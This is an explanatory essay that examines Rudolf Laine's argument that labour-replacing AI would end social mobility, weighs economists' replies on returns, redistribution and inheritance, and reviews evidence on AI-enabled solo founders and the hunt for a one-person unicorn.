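# Does AGI end social mobility? Rudolf Laine's argument and the objection from AI entrepreneurship

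## What Laine argued

Social mobility is the movement of people and families between positions in society, usually positions of wealth or income. In December 2024 the essayist Rudolf Laine argued that it would end once artificial intelligence can do nearly all the work that people are now paid to do, because those who start without money would no longer have a way to rise. The main objection is that if AI lets one person found and run a firm at little cost, people without money should find it easier to rise than before. Laine agrees that AI helps founders now, so the disagreement is about a later period, when AI may be able to do the founder's job too.

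Laine works at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and earlier co-founded another, Workshop Labs, according to *Rudolf Laine*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Before that he researched AI safety. He published the essay as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* on his Substack newsletter and as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted it on 28 December under the name L Rudolf L. For his reasoning on why states treat people well, he refers readers to two of his earlier posts, one reviewing the book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* and one on the link between moral values and economic growth.

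### The terms

Laine defines labour as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital goods, such as factories, data centres and software, are things people have built to produce other things. He uses "capital" for both these goods and the money that can pay for them, and "money" when he wants to exclude the goods. Nuclear power plants and military robots are therefore both capital.

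Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Laine makes a stronger assumption, which he calls labour-replacing AI. He assumes that AI is better, faster or cheaper than people at the vast majority of tasks that now earn a wage, so human work on those tasks has lost nearly all its market value. AGI might not bring this about at once, because people could still earn a living from the work at which machines don't outperform them.

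In the essay, Laine asks what would follow from the assumption and does not defend it. He later offered some support for it in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays written with Luke Drago. They quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who reasons that abundant machine labour would make capital and land the scarce inputs, while people, unlike machines, cannot live on less than it costs to feed them. Barnett guesses that there is roughly a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. So even on a forecast that Drago and Laine chose to cite, the assumption is far from certain to hold within a working lifetime.

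Mobility can be relative or absolute. Relative mobility means moving up or down the wealth ranking. Absolute mobility means becoming better off than before, or than one's parents, whatever happens to one's rank. If every family's wealth grew a hundredfold, there would be enormous absolute mobility but no relative mobility.

Laine predicts the end of relative mobility but allows for huge absolute gains. He imagines American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. If the amount their wealth could buy for human needs doubled 16 times, a rise of about 70,000-fold, that 1% could pay the equivalent of $500,000 to every person on Earth. At one doubling every six months, this would take eight years. He warns that slower growth, or a transition that strips much of the world's population of power, could put material comfort at risk as well.

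### The argument

Given labour-replacing AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Money buys results more easily than ever before.
2. People's work gives them less leverage than ever before.
3. Outlier success, Laine's term for rising far above one's starting money and power through one's own work, becomes impossible in most or all fields.
4. No great levelling of wealth takes place, within countries or between them.
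5. Therefore those who hold significant capital when labour-replacing AI arrives keep a permanent lead.

Laine bases his premise about money on the difficulty of hiring exceptional people today. That difficulty would disappear if anyone with enough computing power could copy an exceptional AI worker. He thinks large-scale redistribution is unlikely. He also expects money to survive unless a single AI system plans the whole economy. Parties who trade need prices, and even an immense output is finite, so somebody has to allocate it.

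He tests the premise about outlier success by considering each route to it. He grants that AI has made entrepreneurship easier so far, but thinks strong enough AI would probably make human founders obsolete. In the hard sciences, he expects the era of human achievement to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong. Intellectuals such as Keynes and Hayek were influential because of their worldviews, which call for moral judgement as well as technical skill. Laine suspects that such worldviews are influential partly because genius is rare, and that none would stand out in a flood of AI-written ideologies. He sees politics as the least affected route, because most people probably want a human in the job, politicians write the rules, and AI may make campaigns cheaper, although well-funded candidates would gain an advantage if others couldn't afford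 the best AI. Military conquest has not been a practical way to the top since Napoleon, and Laine is unsure whether AI would make coups easier or harder.

Laine hedges these judgements with "probably" and "might". He concludes that labour-replacing AI would worsen the chances of every kind of outlier success, but a few paragraphs later he lists as a premise the much stronger claim that such success "in most or all areas is now impossible". The weaker claim supports a steep fall in movement from the bottom to the very top. To conclude that social mobility ends, he needs the stronger claim, and he also needs people below the top to stop changing rank, which the fate of a few exceptional careers cannot show. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander restates the argument and adds a step that would fill this gap, which is that everyone earns about the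 same return on their investments.

### Why states have needed their people

Most people's power comes from their work. Someone pays them to solve a problem, and they can bargain because they can stop working. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work, could replace their wages but not their bargaining position, so Laine asks why a state would keep paying it.

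Laine gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. The first is that Enlightenment thought put the individual at the centre of politics. The second is that societies became rich enough to help their poor without going bankrupt, and new technology, such as effective medicine, gave them better ways to do it. The third is that states had an incentive to care, which he thinks other writers have underrated. An industrial state that wants to keep up with its rivals needs efficient markets, schools that produce skilled workers and a middle class with money to spend. It also gains by using talent from any class and allowing enough freedom for science and the arts to thrive. Feudal rulers, by contrast, did best by taking what they could from illiterate peasants and spending much of it on wars with their neighbours.

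If Laine is right about talent, the schools and open careers through which poor children rise exist in good part because they benefit the state.

Labour-replacing AI would remove that return. A state that spent less on its people and more on its AI would gain on its competitors. Strikes would lose their force in an economy that could run without the strikers, as would coup threats from soldiers the state no longer needed. Citizens could no longer promise that investing in them would make the country stronger in ten years. Laine expects people to become "less a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant", so he does not foresee a return to feudal extraction. Rich countries would also lose their main economic reason to admit immigrants, which would remove one of the ways people born in poor countries now move up. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker supply our dinner out of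 self-interest rather than benevolence. Laine argues that after labour-replacing AI, the good treatment of ordinary people would depend on benevolence alone.

Democracy is the best counterweight Laine can find, because equal representation is already embedded in many of the world's strongest institutions. But by his figures, only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, and 27% live in closed autocracies. Humane states would also have to compete with less scrupulous ones, which could eventually drive spending on human welfare towards zero. He therefore wants people to lock in good treatment while they still have leverage.

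Reviewing the essay about a year later, Laine listed among the unresolved questions its argument depends on how far "selectionist" accounts like this incentive account are true, and under which AGI scenarios. He admitted that he had no answer. Selectionist accounts explain the decency of modern institutions by competition. On this view, the institutions best at gathering power survive, and at present those happen to be ones that treat people fairly well.

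Laine has also offered counterarguments in replies to readers. Rival states might sustain cooperation, and a trivial fraction of an AGI economy might be enough for everyone to prosper. He has cited the historian Christopher Brown on eighteenth-century Britain, where early opposition to slavery drew more on Britons' belief that they were a uniquely free people than on arguments about the welfare of slaves. In that case, the self-image of the powerful led them to protect people who had almost no leverage. This weakens the inference that an elite with no incentive to care about others won't care about them. It is weaker evidence that social mobility would survive, since a benevolent elite could guarantee everyone a good income without changing who is richer than whom.

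### Three outcomes

In the best case Laine imagines, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone benefits and the standard of living is high. But ambition is limited to social and political games within one's own circle, and people matter only because of something they or someone close to them did before AGI. His example is an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff. Children in this world will "live their lives in the shadow of their parents, with social mobility extinct". Laine therefore expects relative mobility to end even in his best case.

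In a worse case, AI trillionaires have almost unchecked power and there is a permanent aristocracy, whose membership depends on how much capital people held at the transition. Laine expects the underclass to accept its place, as most feudal peasants did. In the worst case, humanity dies out, possibly through a slow process in which competition keeps favouring the growth of AI power over human prosperity. He gives no probability for any of the three cases.

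### What readers took from it

Laine added a note at the top of the essay because many readers had treated it as a discussion of whether to save money before AGI arrives. He wrote that his main point was that labour-replacing AI shifts importance from human to non-human factors of production, which gives society less incentive to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and entrenched. He complained that people were reading "capital" as money alone, or were taking inequality between humans as the chief concern.

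In the later review, Laine goes further in the same direction and names power, ambition and dynamism as the real subjects. Laine argues that ambition matters because it is the main way human work can push the world somewhere that material incentives and vested interests would not take it, and that moral and social progress often begins when somebody from below challenges whoever is on top. On this view, mobility is valuable mostly as a source of change. Laine would presumably still consider a society static if middling families traded places every generation but no newcomer ever reached the top.

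Laine was partly responsible for the misreading. He opened the essay by attacking the saying that money won't matter after AGI, a choice he later called probably confusing and misleading. He also conceded in the essay that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. But he wrote that he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it, and he urged people to pursue ambitious projects now, while the future order is still unsettled.

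When Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* in April 2025, they said that most of the series was new and that they had heavily reworked their earlier writing. Laine's essay became the third chapter. It follows an account of how firms would automate from the bottom of the career ladder up, starting with a freeze on entry-level hiring. It precedes a comparison with the resource curse, in which states that live off oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because the revenue doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine propose watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes for signs of the same problem with AI. That share averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, and a large rise towards Norway's dependence on oil (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia's (75%) would be a sign.

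Their evidence also shows that governments with a similar incentive can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who hold that rulers set welfare policy according to the threats they see to their own survival. Oil doesn't remove such threats, but AI that could also staff the army and the bureaucracy might, which is one reason Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Norway escaped the resource curse, but it had a stable democracy and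 a competent civil service before it found oil.

The series also makes the forecast conditional. Social mobility will stop "if we do nothing", and Drago and Laine propose to prevent this by hardening the world against AI catastrophes, spreading AI that extends what ordinary people can do, and strengthening democratic institutions. The series also softens the wording on founders. In 2024 Laine allowed for "some narrow world" in which AI stays mostly a tool and human entrepreneurs keep succeeding because they supply agency and direction, while the 2025 version calls this "a possible future".

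## Why the order of wealth might stop changing

A household's wealth changes from year to year according to a simple budget equation:

next year's wealth = (1 + return) × this year's wealth + earnings + transfers − spending

Two households can swap places in the order of wealth only if they differ in their returns, earnings, transfers or spending. The return is the rate at which investments gain value or pay income, and transfers are gifts, inheritances and state payments, minus taxes. Labour-replacing AI would remove most earnings, so whether relative mobility ends depends on returns, transfers and spending.

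### How today's richest people got there

Norway's tax registers cover the whole population, so economists can follow the same households for decades. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, by Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, uses records from 1993 to 2019 to trace the financial histories of the richest 0.1% of households aged 50 to 54. About a quarter of these households, the "Old Money", were already in the top 0.1% of their age group in their mid-twenties. Another quarter, the "New Money", started with slightly more debt than assets on average and inherited almost nothing.

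People do reach the top 0.1% from below, but rarely. About 24% of the top group had started in the bottom 90%. Since the bottom 90% is 900 times larger than the top 0.1%, this implies that roughly one in 3,750 people who started there reached the top group. Of those who started in the top 0.1%, about one in four were still there.

Hubmer and colleagues also calculated how much each term in the budget contributed to the wealth gap between the richest households and the middle half. They replaced the rich households' figures with the middle group's, one term at a time, and recalculated the rich households' wealth. Higher saving rates explained 39% of the gap, inheritances 33%, returns 25% and labour income only 3%. For the New Money, saving rates explained 50%, returns 38% and labour income 13%.

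AI could reduce movement to the top by more than the small amount these figures might suggest, because part of what the accounts record as the New Money's income from capital was presumably a reward for running a business well. By their fifties the New Money held 95% of their portfolios in private businesses, and they had earned 18% a year on their stakes in companies, against 8.5% for the Old Money. AI that could run a firm as well as its owner would remove that advantage along with wages.

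### If every fortune grew at the same rate

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that once AI does all the work, everyone might earn the same return because everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and each person's share of total wealth would stay roughly where it was at the transition.

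In the following invented example, one person starts with $1,000,000 and another with $10,000. Both reinvest all their returns for ten years. In two of the cases, the poorer person also saves part of their wages at the end of each year.

| Annual return | Poorer person's yearly saving from wages | Richer person's final wealth | Poorer person's final wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $6.19 million | $61,900 | 100 to 1 |
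| 20% | $50,000 | $6.19 million | $1.36 million | 4.6 to 1 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $1.02 billion | $61.4 million | 17 to 1 |

Wages close most of the wealth gap, but without them the ratio of wealth never changes. The case with a 100% return matters because Alexander expects enormous returns in the first years of an AI boom. Returns multiply existing wealth while wages only add to it, so very fast growth would make catching up harder even for someone who still had a job.

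### Whether returns would be equal

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect returns to differ and inequality to keep growing as a result. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) discusses Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to rise from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Góes (2025), in *Testing Piketty's Hypothesis on the Drivers of Income Inequality*, also found no support for Piketty's predictions about income inequality in 30 years of data from 18 advanced economies. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as production needs workers, adding machines makes each machine less useful and workers more valuable, just as extra hammers are of little use without extra hands. Returns then fall and wages rise, which limits the growth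 of large fortunes. They argue that this limit will disappear once robots can replace workers.

Trammell and Patel reason that, from then on, income inequality would level off only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, they suggest, it would settle at an extreme level, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. This coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives all the income. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

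Trammell and Patel doubt that people would save at the same rate or earn the same return. When nearly all income comes from investments, anyone who keeps saving more than others will pull ahead. Equal access to AI advice would not guarantee equal returns, because richer investors can buy more of it and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. The share of American corporate capital in privately held firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They concede that AI might narrow the gap in returns by pooling small savings or by making private companies easier to value.

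The Norwegian data partly support both sides. Over 26 years, households in the bottom half earned 1.4% a year on their net wealth, while the top 0.1% earned 9.1%, mainly because they held much more of their wealth in companies. They earned about 11% on those company stakes, less than the 16% or more that other households in the top tenth earned on theirs. A good AI adviser could therefore narrow the gap by moving small savers' money from cash into shares, although most of the company wealth at the top is in private businesses that small savers cannot buy.

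Predicting that inequality will rise is different from predicting that the order of wealth will stop changing. If returns simply increase with wealth, the gaps widen and nobody changes places, but if people save at different rates, some will overtake others. Suppose both people in the illustration earn 20% a year on their wealth, but the richer one spends half of that return while the poorer one reinvests all of it and lives on a state payment. The poorer person takes the lead after 53 years.

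Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save most and take the right amount of risk. Wealthy families could still overtake one another, but someone who starts with little would have to gamble and, they warn, "will probably go bust". They also expect an end to what they call "wealth churn". At present, founders and early employees receive much of the gain from fast-growing firms, so the biggest new fortunes don't go entirely to the biggest past investors. If AI systems founded the firms instead, the investors who owned those systems would keep that gain too. On this account, Alexander is wrong that shares of wealth would stay fixed, but Laine's conclusion about newcomers mostly holds.

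Brian Albrecht gives the strongest economic reply in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He grants that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but argues that labour's share would fall to zero only in an extreme case, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people at every task or capital keeps accumulating for ever without its return falling below what investors demand. That return must cover obsolescence as well as reward investors for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because newer models replace it, and savers want 3% for waiting, capital must keep yielding more than 33% however much of it there already is. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

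If Albrecht is right, people without capital would still have wages to save. But Albrecht disputes Laine's starting assumption about paid work and doesn't address what would follow if it were true. He also treats inequality as a split between workers and owners, which he acknowledges is a simplification, and this leaves open whether the wealth of large owners would grow faster than that of small ones.

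Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but doubts two unstated premises, that humans rather than AI systems will go on owning most capital and that property rights will hold however large the fortunes become. *On owning galaxies*, a reply to Patel and others, blames a lack of imagination for the belief that AI shares will one day buy galaxies. The collapse of property rights would upset the old order of wealth, but it would not give people without money any particular advantage in the new one.

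### Saved incomes and divided fortunes

Without wages, people could still save part of a universal basic income. Alexander imagines a payment of $50,000 a year while investments grow about a thousandfold annually. Someone who invested half the payment would have $25 million a year later, while someone who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. But a billionaire would have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much as the saver. Saving would therefore change the order among people who start with similar amounts, but it would do almost nothing for anyone's chance of reaching the top. It would also favour people alive at the transition over those born later, whose savings would have less time to compound. Alexander thinks this gap between generations may be more interesting than the one between today's rich and poor.

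Large families used to break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four more, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might let some rich people have thousands of children, but Alexander points out that others would not, so some fortunes would stay whole. Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to become more important, because children could no longer make up for a small inheritance by working, and because trusts can stop heirs from spending the capital. Families could still squander their fortunes, though they could hardly ever recover them, and each family that fell would move others up a place through no effort of their own. If medicine ended ageing, as Zvi expects in such a world, even inheritance would become rare.

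### Whether politics would level fortunes

Laine assumes that no great levelling will take place, based on *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. Scheidel attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to deliberate political choice. Laine adds that countries and companies racing to exploit AI would need to court the owners of capital, which would make redistribution a lower political priority.

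Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would intervene. He argues that voters may oppose wealth taxes while the economy needs capitalists to make it grow, but may feel less generous towards immortal plutocrats who do no work. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, since the state would no longer have to reward hard work and enterprise. The newsletter Better Than Random, in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, adds that unless the change came overnight, voters or rebels would force some redistribution along the way. Scheidel's record is a limited guide because every society in it depended on human labour, but it does show how rarely people have voted large fortunes away, even when they had enough votes to do so.

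In November 2026, 52% of California voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires, as ABC News reported in *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. But they extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, so they were not against taxing the rich in general. Opponents of the wealth tax had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their tax payments. That concern applies to an economy in which the state still depends on the rich for revenue, so the vote is weak evidence against Alexander's forecast. However, the opponents raised more than $333 million and outspent supporters by ten to one, which suggests how hard the owners of much larger fortunes could fight such a tax.

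Investors could also move their capital out of reach of taxes more easily. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who responds to a tax rise by putting all new investment into another country. At a 5% return, the investor takes about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other. At a 100% return, this takes at most a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes on capital, but expect this to be difficult. Albrecht objects that a worldwide tax would still discourage saving, and that as long as people work, they would pay for it through lower wages.

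Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave aside how the state would raise the money and compare the main ways to hand it out:

- Universal basic income gives everyone cash.
- Universal basic services give everyone free necessities, which could include food and housing.
- A sovereign wealth fund owns capital on behalf of the public and distributes the dividends.
- Universal basic capital gives citizens assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund, perhaps with limits on selling them.

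Trammell and Ho treat basic services as an uncommon proposal. The other proposals differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital itself. In the most extreme version Trammell and Ho consider, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and could switch it off, much as workers can now go on strike. The case for control rests on the same worry about state incentives as Laine's argument. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour is not considered very valuable, above all the elderly.

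Redistribution would not restore mobility by itself, because a tax that takes more from the rich usually narrows the gaps between people without changing their order. But when the gaps are narrow, modest differences in thrift or luck are enough to change a person's rank, so a more equal society could have considerable mobility even without wages.

### Movement between countries

National redistribution would do little for people in countries with no AI wealth to share. Laine points out that states would struggle to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and fears "a global caste system based on country of birth".

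Trammell and Patel describe an economic mechanism that could stop the order of wealth from changing. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of underused labour and could make it more productive by importing equipment and methods developed elsewhere. When a poor country catches up, its people rise together in the world's order of wealth, without having to overtake their neighbours. Machines that need no workers would remove that advantage, and countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

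Natural resources could help some countries move up, but only to a limited extent. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. A poor country could try to tax its robot factories, but it would have to compete with every other place where the owners could build them.

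### Whether rank matters amid abundance

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asks in *AI and the Human Condition* whether it matters who owns the robots if they satisfy everyone's material desires. He accepts that people judge their lives by comparison with others and would probably continue to. But he expects them to keep wanting art, conversation and company from other humans, which would create paid work that machines could not take over. If he is right, some people could still move up the order of wealth through what they earn.

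Zvi would happily let others own galaxies in exchange for a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing. He still takes inequality seriously because great wealth gives its owners power over other people. This is closer to Laine's concern, and abundance would not remove it.

Alexander takes the argument from abundance furthest in a later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks AI will most likely bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" of futures in which a few oligarchs capture the wealth. Even in those futures, he writes, the reader would be fine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that at worst the reader would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's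 galaxies. He concedes that in those futures the next few years would be people's last chance to get rich and to make a mark on the world. He therefore answers the fear of poverty but not Laine's complaint about lost ambition.

It also relies on the rich staying generous. In the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, readers asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge, or if the wealth went to someone who had never made one. A reader who had spent years working with wealthy donors wrote that they can solve narrow problems, especially in public health, but never give enough money with few enough conditions to change the lives of most people they mean to help. Others pointed to the 236 billionaires who have promised to give away at least half their wealth, and argued that one generous person among the owners of galaxies would be enough.

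That might be true for a while, but the recipients could not make the donor or the donor's heirs continue. Trammell and Ho imagine a stable version, in which robot owners cooperate with one another only as long as each pays something to the rest of the population. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

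## How AI makes a firm cheaper to start, and what has been measured

Someone who owns a growing business doesn't depend on donors, who can stop giving. The Norwegians who rose to the top from nothing also held nearly all their wealth in their own businesses. For people without money, the obstacle has usually been the cost of starting one. A founder had to pay a team for months before the first sale, hire people with skills the founder lacked, and persuade investors to cover these costs in return for part of the firm.

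AI reduces each of these costs. It can write code, answer customers and produce advertising for a fraction of an employee's salary, and it lets people build products they were never trained to build. A founder with a small wage bill needs less money from investors and keeps more of the firm. This ought to help people without capital most, because the rich could always hire a team. Laine accepts that AI helps founders now.

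Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, describes a founder who fits the objection. Dana Snyder advises non-profit organisations on fundraising and has no technical background. In six months she used AI coding tools to build a software platform that guides charities through setting up a monthly giving programme. She wanted to reach the roughly 93% of American non-profits that are too small to afford a human consultant. She now manages most of her clients through the platform and is still the firm's only full-time employee.

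Cloud computing, online shops and freelance platforms had been making firms cheaper to start for years before AI. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that fifteen or twenty years ago, firms about a year old had seven to nine people, and that by two or three years ago they had only three or four. Because AI has continued an existing trend, it is hard to say how much of the recent growth in tiny firms is due to AI.

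### Applications to start a business

In the United States, people usually file for a tax number or register with a state before their business starts trading, and the Census Bureau counts these applications. It labels an application "high-propensity" if the business will probably hire workers within two years. The Bureau estimates this with a statistical model, using the industry, the type of filing and whether the applicant plans to pay wages.

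*The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post by economists at the payments company Stripe, reports that total applications have risen quickly since late 2024, while high-propensity applications have stayed roughly flat. The Economist's *America has become an entrepreneur's paradise* puts the high-propensity share at 30% last year, down from 38% in 2019. A 27% rise in total applications would produce that fall even if the number of likely employers had not changed, so the falling share doesn't mean that fewer employers are starting up.

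Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute finding that high-propensity applications in January were 15.1% higher than a year earlier. A single month can be well above a flat trend, so this is compatible with the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to conclude that new firms have stopped hiring.

Applications can also surge for reasons that have little to do with starting a business. In 2020 the government offered pandemic loans to small businesses that had little more than a tax number, and many people applied for a tax number. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that no comparable subsidy exists now. They also cite increases in registrations abroad since 2017, of about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. Registrations grew faster in 2025, but the AI tools in question did not exist for much of the period.

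The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing industries. The economist Liya Palagashvili, who discussed her paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Independent Work* in a Hoover Institution interview, found that solo applications had risen by nearly 27% since early 2024 in the sectors that use AI most, such as finance and professional services, but had stayed flat in construction and wholesale trade. According to a summary of her work in The AI Daily Brief's *AI Is Making One-Person Million-Dollar Companies More Common* (2026), solo self-employment rose by about 20% between 2022 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the least exposed.

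This pattern may arise because AI makes it easier for consultants and programmers to work for themselves, or because it makes it harder for them to find a job. Rembrand Koning, who studies entrepreneurship at Harvard Business School, thinks a weak job market has pushed some people into starting businesses after long searches for work. He made the point in a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, which the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) summarised in *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026). Someone who loses a well-paid job and becomes a freelancer adds to the count of new businesses but may well be downwardly mobile.

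### What solo firms earn

Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, reporting the same *Journal* story, says that thousands of one-person businesses now take in more than $1 million a year, according to Stripe's payments data. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number taking in more than $10 million tripled.

These are large increases in a very small group. Nolan cites Census figures showing that the United States had 29.8 million businesses without employees in 2022. They took in around $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each before costs. If 10,000 of them took in more than $1 million, that would be one in every 3,000.

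Counting such firms is also difficult. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that businesses with revenue above certain thresholds had employees, so it reclassified solo businesses that exceeded them. Raising the thresholds caused a jump in the official number of high-earning solo businesses. Stripe's count avoids that problem but covers only Stripe's customers. Tedeschi and colleagues say that Stripe cannot tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so its count depends on how well it identifies them later. Stripe also earns money when people start businesses and take payments, so it has an interest in good news about entrepreneurship.

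However, some of the least favorable figures come from Stripe itself. Solo founders accounted for a record 63% of the corporations formed in the early part of the second quarter of 2026 through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up American companies. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) compares solo startups' revenue in their first six months. Median revenue fell 23% from 2024 to 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%. Top-decile founders made 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from about 34 times four years earlier. The two yearly changes imply a ratio of about 40 in 2024, so most of the widening happened between 2024 and 2025.

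The lower median means that the typical new entrant is earning less at a time when AI is supposed to be making entry worthwhile. It doesn't prove that any particular founder is worse off. If founding becomes easy, more people will try it casually and pull the median down, even if everyone who would have founded a firm anyway does better.

One reason may be that AI helps founders make products faster than it helps them find customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). When more products compete for about the same number of users, the average product gets fewer of them. A newcomer can then gain users only by taking them from other firms, and well-known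 firms have the advantage in keeping theirs.

Carey's other comparisons are more encouraging for people without money. Among firms that took no outside investment, after two years the top 1% of solo founders earned within 5% of what the top 1% of founding teams earned. The most successful solo founders were slightly more likely than the median to live outside the United States, and many sold to American customers early. This could let a programmer in a poor country move up economically without a visa. But among all startups, including those with investors, the top 10% of teams earned less than the top 10% of solo founders at first and 53% more by the end of the second year.

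### Who benefits from AI help

Unlike revenue figures, a randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the talent of the people who use it. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an early one in Kenya in 2023, published as *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either access to an AI mentor over WhatsApp or a standard business guide.

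On average the mentor made no difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been doing badly did roughly 8% worse than similar owners without the mentor. The advice widened the gap between owners who were already ahead and the rest, which works against mobility. The mentor ran on GPT-4, which current models have far surpassed, and it could only give advice. An AI agent that does the work might help weak managers more, because they would no longer have to carry out the advice themselves.

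Founders would still have to judge whether the AI's work was any good. Eggers ran an exercise with Microsoft in which business students tried to build startups using AI agents. He told Nolan that the agents carried out separate tasks well and sped up brainstorming, but that the students lacked the specialist knowledge to check the results and were "taking it on faith". This is a teacher's impression and not a measured effect, but it suggests why experience might remain valuable even when AI makes the tasks cheap to carry out.

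In a study of 50,000 young firms, Koning and colleagues also compared startups built around AI with other startups. The AI startups had about 25% fewer employees, but investors valued them about as highly, so their value per employee was about a third higher. This is good for founders but less good for people who might have become rich as a startup's tenth or twentieth employee, which requires neither an idea nor money. Koning notes that the effect on total employment depends on whether the growth in the number of firms outweighs their smaller size.

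### The search for a one-person unicorn

A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion, and a one-person unicorn would have no employees besides its founder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, popularized the idea. He told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, that he and other technology executives had a "betting pool" on the year the first such company would appear. Altman said that a one-person unicorn would have been unimaginable without AI and "now will happen". *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) made the betting pool widely known in February 2024 and reported that the interview took place at a conference the previous September.

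Small teams had built valuable companies before. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees. In 2008 the dating website Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with no staff except its founder, Markus Frind. But Frind had about 75 employees by the time he sold it in 2015, for $575 million. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, expected some future claimants to qualify only on a technicality, by using contractors for work that neither the founder nor the AI could do.

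No known company has met the definition so far, even with the asterisk. In March, Garfinkle's *The one-person unicorn* (2026) compared such a company to a mythical creature that people discuss but may never find. In June, *Milliardenfirma mit einem Angestellten* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, still described it as something that could soon appear. The headline of International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), published in November, refers to a company a thousand times smaller.

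These are the main candidates and forerunners:

| Company | People | Sale price or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2012 | 13 employees | $1 billion |
| Plenty of Fish, 2015 | About 75 employees | $575 million |
| Base44, 2025 | Built by one founder | $80 million |
| Polsia, 2026 | The founder alone | $250 million |
| Medvi, 2026 | The founder and his brother | None reported; the $1.8 billion often quoted is projected revenue |

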